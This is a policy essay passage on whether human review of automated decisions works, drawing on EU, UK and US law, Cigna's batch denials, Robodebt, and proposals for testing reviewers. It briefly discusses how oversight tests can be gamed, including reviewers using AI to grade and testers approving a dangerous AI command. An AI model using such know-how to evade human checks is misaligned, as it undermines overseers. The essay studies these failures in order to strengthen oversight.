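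In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA had calculated for someone whose loan application a bank then refused. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). According to the law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

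How often a bank follows a score is a reasonable guide to whether its staff are making the decisions, but it doesn't show whether they catch mistakes. Green reports that regulators' guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that decisions are automated. A company could pass such a test by having its staff overrule the software at random. If 200 of 10,000 automated decisions were wrong and the staff reversed a random 5%, they would correct about 10 mistakes and introduce about 490.

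The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the regulators' test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". But the Act lets organizations automate most significant decisions openly, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. This gives British companies less reason to employ a token reviewer, but anyone wronged by a decision has to notice the mistake and complain.

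Some US states regulate particular uses. Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use it for decisions with serious effects. The reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny care on that ground, after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

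| Law | Must a person take part? | Must they be able to change the decision? | Must anyone show that they catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Oversight must be "effective", but the Act sets no test |
| GDPR | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, according to regulators | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually only if the person affected asks | Yes | No |
| Washington | Yes | Yes | No, although agencies must test the software |
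| California | Yes, for denials | Yes, they make the decision | No |

### Can a regulator prove that oversight failed?

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could set a demanding standard. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that suppliers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias, but they see a considerable risk that suppliers will just put a warning in the instructions. A warning would probably do little. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

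Enforcing the stricter reading would be hard. If a clerk approves one wrong recommendation, an inspector can't tell whether the clerk deferred to the machine or would have made the same mistake alone. An experiment that re-creates the work could settle that, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to cost too much for most legal cases. They think courts will instead rely on expert witnesses, who might look at the time stamps on decisions, though those would expose only the most hurried reviews.

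People may also disagree about what counts as an error. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a hiring system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the supplier's 80% fairness threshold. The employer might still consider the result fair, and a court applying discrimination law could disagree with either. With groups this small, choosing one more woman would remove the gap.

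The Act's duties also don't match the causes of automation bias. The supplier controls what appears on the reviewer's screen and the employer controls the workload, but the Act mentions the bias only among the supplier's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty, which is a plausible reading, but the Act doesn't state it. A supplier worried about liability might also design its system to encourage reviewers to overrule its recommendations, since rejecting good ones would harm the employer and the people affected rather than the supplier.

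Some systems may be exempt from Article 14. A supplier can decide for itself that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority has to confirm this decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to follow a system that is only meant to support them. The exemption depends on proper human review, but a supplier that uses it doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for that review.

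### A doctor's signature at Cigna

American insurers generally need a doctor to approve a refusal to pay on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals that ProPublica described in 2023. Cigna's PxDx software compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would cover it. The software passed mismatches to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, or about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals.

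Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes rather than AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient could still get the bill. The 1.2 seconds shows that the doctors weren't reviewing files, but if Cigna's list was accurate, most of the refusals may still have been correct under its policies.

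Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law. One issue was whether the company could rely on software when its insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

Newer state laws are more specific about the review. California requires the professional to consider the individual patient. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medically based denial individually and use independent judgment. A doctor who signs a batch of unopened files would struggle to meet either standard, but one who looks at each file for ten seconds might claim to have met them.

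A proper review need not be very expensive. If it took five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, each review would cost $12.50, and reviewing 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million. If the average claim were worth $200, the reviews would cover their cost as long as at least one claim in 16 deserved refusal. If fewer did, the insurer would save money by paying every claim without review.

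### Who gets the blame?

Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

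Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate a match could only be a lead, so the detective was at fault for relying on it. But Green is right that the people who chose and sold the system also deserved much of the blame.

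He argues that oversight rules encourage this kind of blame-shifting. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that all three approaches assume people can supervise algorithms, which most research suggests they cannot do. In his view, the rules make faulty systems look safe, so agencies adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.

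One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because they could use their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use the scores unless they can change sentences, in which case courts need evidence that judges use them well.

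His criticism of the court's reasoning is convincing. His broader claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems has less support, because he gives examples but doesn't compare places with and without such rules. Some of his evidence about reviewers is positive. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. That fits the other evidence that people supervise software better when they have information it lacks.

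### What a hit rate leaves out

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. The right to human intervention lets people explain facts that the software didn't have. It also gives reviewers cases that are much more likely to contain errors, because people are more likely to complain when something has gone wrong. Social media users, for example, won 30% of their appeals under the Digital Services Act, while a moderator rechecking random posts would find errors in a far smaller share.

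Green objects that appeals come after the harm and depend on people having the time and knowledge to make them. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica. Even if Cigna had corrected every mistake that patients appealed, most of its mistakes would probably have stood.

People may also want a human decision for its own sake. Green accepts that many find it dehumanizing to have an algorithm judge them, and that some decisions need human judgment about ethics or individual circumstances. Hit rates don't measure the value of that human judgment, but a reviewer who never opens the file doesn't provide it either. Two Marsh McLennan employees writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that an organization should decide what oversight is for before choosing who does it. A reviewer needs to know the subject to check accuracy and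 the rules to check legal compliance.

Another reply is that people slow down errors that nobody foresaw. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without them. From 2016, software calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts by averaging their annual income, largely without the staff who had previously looked into discrepancies. The government went from about 20,000 such cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and it wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people. Officials could have foreseen the problem, because they had received early legal warnings, but manual checks would still have limited how many people it affected.

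This kind of protection works even if reviewers aren't vigilant. Ten clerks who spend five minutes on each letter can approve at most 960 in an eight-hour day, even if they miss every mistake, which gives the first recipients time to complain. A limit on how many letters the software can send would do the same more cheaply. But clerks who also call an employer or ask for a payslip might find out why the letters are wrong.

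### Writing a better rule

Lawmakers could require evidence that oversight works, or they could rely less on having a person review each decision.

| Rule | Main cost | How an organization could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hit rate | Hundreds of test cases with known answers | Use easy errors, or flag nearly everything |
| Regular planted-error tests with published results | Reviewers' time and outside testers | Warn reviewers, or use the best ones on test days |
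| Limit on cases per reviewer | More reviewers, or fewer decisions | Leave cases open on the screen without reading them |
| Proof before deployment | Delay, and new tests after major changes | Test fresh, motivated reviewers on frequent errors |
| Outside review of the whole system | Auditors and access to data | Report averages that hide failures affecting small groups |

A rule that sets a minimum hit rate also needs to limit false alarms, because a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of only 1 could catch 80% of bad items by also flagging 44% of good ones. Reviewers might also pass the test by asking another AI for the answers. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Reviewers who did this might catch more errors overall but fewer that software would miss, so a good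 rule would also count how many of those they catch.

Planted-error tests without a pass mark would give organizations less reason to cheat. They would suit large operations best, because a small town might not make enough decisions in a year to measure how often its reviewers catch planted errors. A regulator could instead test reviewers from many towns on the same cases.

Limits on workload are easier to enforce, because software already records how many cases each person handles, but they can be expensive. If an organization makes 10,000 decisions a day and each needs five minutes of review, it needs about 139 reviewers working six hours each. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, points out that a tool may save ten minutes of drafting but require 15 minutes of checking. A workload limit would make that lost time visible. But it wouldn't guarantee better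 decisions, since extra time didn't help the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers.

Green wants government agencies to justify algorithms before deploying them. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all. If people were to oversee it, the agency would run experiments to test how well they do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish the evidence and seek public approval, much as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. When Green wrote, none of the policies he examined required such experiments.

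The cost of these experiments would be significant but not prohibitive for a system that affects thousands of people. The GPT-4 study took about 1,700 hours of participants' time. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators would require empirical tests for every high-risk system. They suggest that technical standards could instead refer to the current state of research. A test before deployment can't show how well reviewers will perform after a year of seeing hardly any errors, so the agency would have to repeat the test during normal work.

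Outside review of the whole system costs less per decision because auditors don't have to look at every case. It works well for finding a faulty rule that affects everyone, such as a wrong entry in an insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, but poorly for helping someone with unusual circumstances, who would still need a right to appeal. For routine decisions, regular audits and an easy appeal probably protect people better than a hurried sign-off on every case. When a decision is hard to reverse, it makes more sense to keep a reviewer and have outsiders plant errors to test whether the reviewer catches them.

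Even a reviewer who catches most errors protects nobody if the organization ignores the result. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found and removed invented cases from an AI-written draft, but that the uncorrected version had been filed. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a particular version of a document, which would be easy to require and inspect.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, rather than software that decides on loans or insurance. The proposed agreement would include independent checks on developers and a guarantee that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

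Being able to tell when AI is going wrong is a stronger requirement than being able to stop it, but the announcement doesn't include a way to measure whether people can tell. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. If those standards define control only as the power to intervene, Anthropic's testers would have met them because they could all have blocked the dangerous command, even though 86% approved it.
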